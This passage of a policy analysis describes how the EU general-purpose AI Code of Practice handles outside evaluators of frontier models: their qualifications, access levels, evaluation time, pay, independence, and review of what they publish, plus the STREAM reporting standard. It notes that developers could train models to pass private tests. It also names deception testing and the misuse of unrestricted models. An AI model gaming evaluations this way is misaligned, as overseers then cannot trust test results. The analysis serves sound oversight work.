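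The objection is reasonable, especially for cybersecurity, where some of the best practitioners have no degree. But it applies less to the final text, which describes the qualifications as indicative and accepts equivalent experience, so a penetration tester with three years of work in the field would qualify. Without the list, each developer could have decided what counted as relevant knowledge, and a developer in a hurry would have had a reason to set a low standard.

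Appendix 3.5 also requires qualified outsiders to evaluate the model. They need significant expertise in the field of harm, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they see. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as either one that has already been through the process or an older model that meets the Code's conditions. It may also proceed without them if it searches early and finds nobody suitable. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call open for 20 business days.

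A developer that uses the second exception must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not specify how much weight this uncertainty should carry, so a developer could acknowledge it and release the model anyway. The Frontier Model Forum reports that people who combine deep domain knowledge with skill in drawing out a model's abilities remain scarce, and the industry submission cites the small number of expert assessors as one reason to make outside evaluation optional. But a developer could also cause its own shortage of evaluators by offering poor pay or only a few days' access.

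### How the Code works in practice

The AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to enforce them with fines from August 2026. Signing the Code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories report on their evaluations to the Commission's AI Office, so outsiders mostly have to rely on what developers publish about their teams.

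The clearest public evidence of a shortfall is in the time evaluators get. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released that model in September 2025, before the Commission could impose fines, so the case may not represent current practice.

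Regulators also need experts to judge whether a developer's team was qualified. The independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. They urged the Commission to copy the UK AI Security Institute, which had recruited leading specialists by approaching them directly, paying far more than government usually does, and hiring quickly.

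### What outside experts may see

The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access to a model, but it does not specify what is adequate in a particular case. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the Code's references to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

| Access to the model | Information about it | When this might be enough |
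|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading the outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| A limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large increase in ability |
| Full access to the internals, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

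These levels suit machine-learning researchers better than other experts. A virologist would have little use for a model's internal calculations but would benefit greatly from more time, the results of earlier tests and a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The Code provides for all three where appropriate. A team with both kinds of expertise could use full access to draw out the model's best answers and have the virologist judge them.

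More access also brings more risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use an unrestricted model to plan a cyberattack, and that someone who works for several developers might carry know-how from one to another. The second risk is hard to avoid when developers all want the same few specialists. Other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and separation of duties, and Charnock and colleagues think AI developers could do the same.

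Evaluators also need protection from developers. Under the Code, a developer may not undermine an outside evaluation by storing or analysing the evaluators' questions and the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise, a developer could learn what a private test contains and train its next model to pass it.

### Pay, independence and publication

A specialist who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient with the developer. METR avoids part of this problem by not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Few organisations can work this way without donors, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field still needs a sustainable source of funding. The Forum also has a fairly broad idea of independence, allowing a developer's own employees to carry out some open-ended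 assessments if they have relevant expertise and are sufficiently independent of the teams whose work they examine.

Developers can also control what outside experts publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text, which METR's other published reports had not required. There is no evidence that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions, but readers can't know what a report would have contained without an approval requirement, and not every evaluator discloses when there is one.

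STREAM, the reporting standard from McCaslin and colleagues, gives readers some means of checking how a test was written and graded. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and chose 28 criteria. For a privately built test, a developer should describe the qualifications and affiliations of the people who wrote the answer key, and say whether anyone checked the key independently. If the developer and an outside organisation wrote the test together, the report should specify the developer's part. If people grade the answers, the report should explain how the developer recruited the graders, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how the developer resolved their disagreements.

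Under the standard, developers should also disclose how long the safety team had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. They should state which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they committed to that interpretation beforehand. These disclosures would make it harder to dismiss an expert's warning without leaving a record.

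STREAM's criterion on graders covers only their qualifications, affiliations, number and recruitment. It doesn't require developers to disclose payment or conflicts of interest, though the graders in STREAM's example of good reporting are paid and have no continuing conflicts. A developer could therefore get full marks on the criterion without disclosing that a grader also held a consulting contract. Full marks also don't show that the evaluation was good, because McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to assess the reporting of an evaluation rather than its quality.

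When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in its report. This keeps the details secret while giving readers more than the developer's word. It works only if the outside body has its own domain experts, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a laboratory protocol can confirm that it exists but not that the answer key is right.

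The AIxBio working group has stricter secrecy rules. According to NTI, members may discuss only lawfully published information and must keep any analysis general. They may not share exact prompts, ways around safeguards, biological protocols or private test data, and removing names from restricted material does not make it acceptable. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet, because US export controls generally do not apply to published information.

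The group's members attend by invitation, their names are not public, and nobody may attribute a remark to a person or organisation. These rules encourage frank criticism of published methods, but they also prevent outsiders from judging whether the group has the right mix of expertise. Because the group bans private material, a virologist who knew of an error in another organisation's unpublished answer key could not raise it there.
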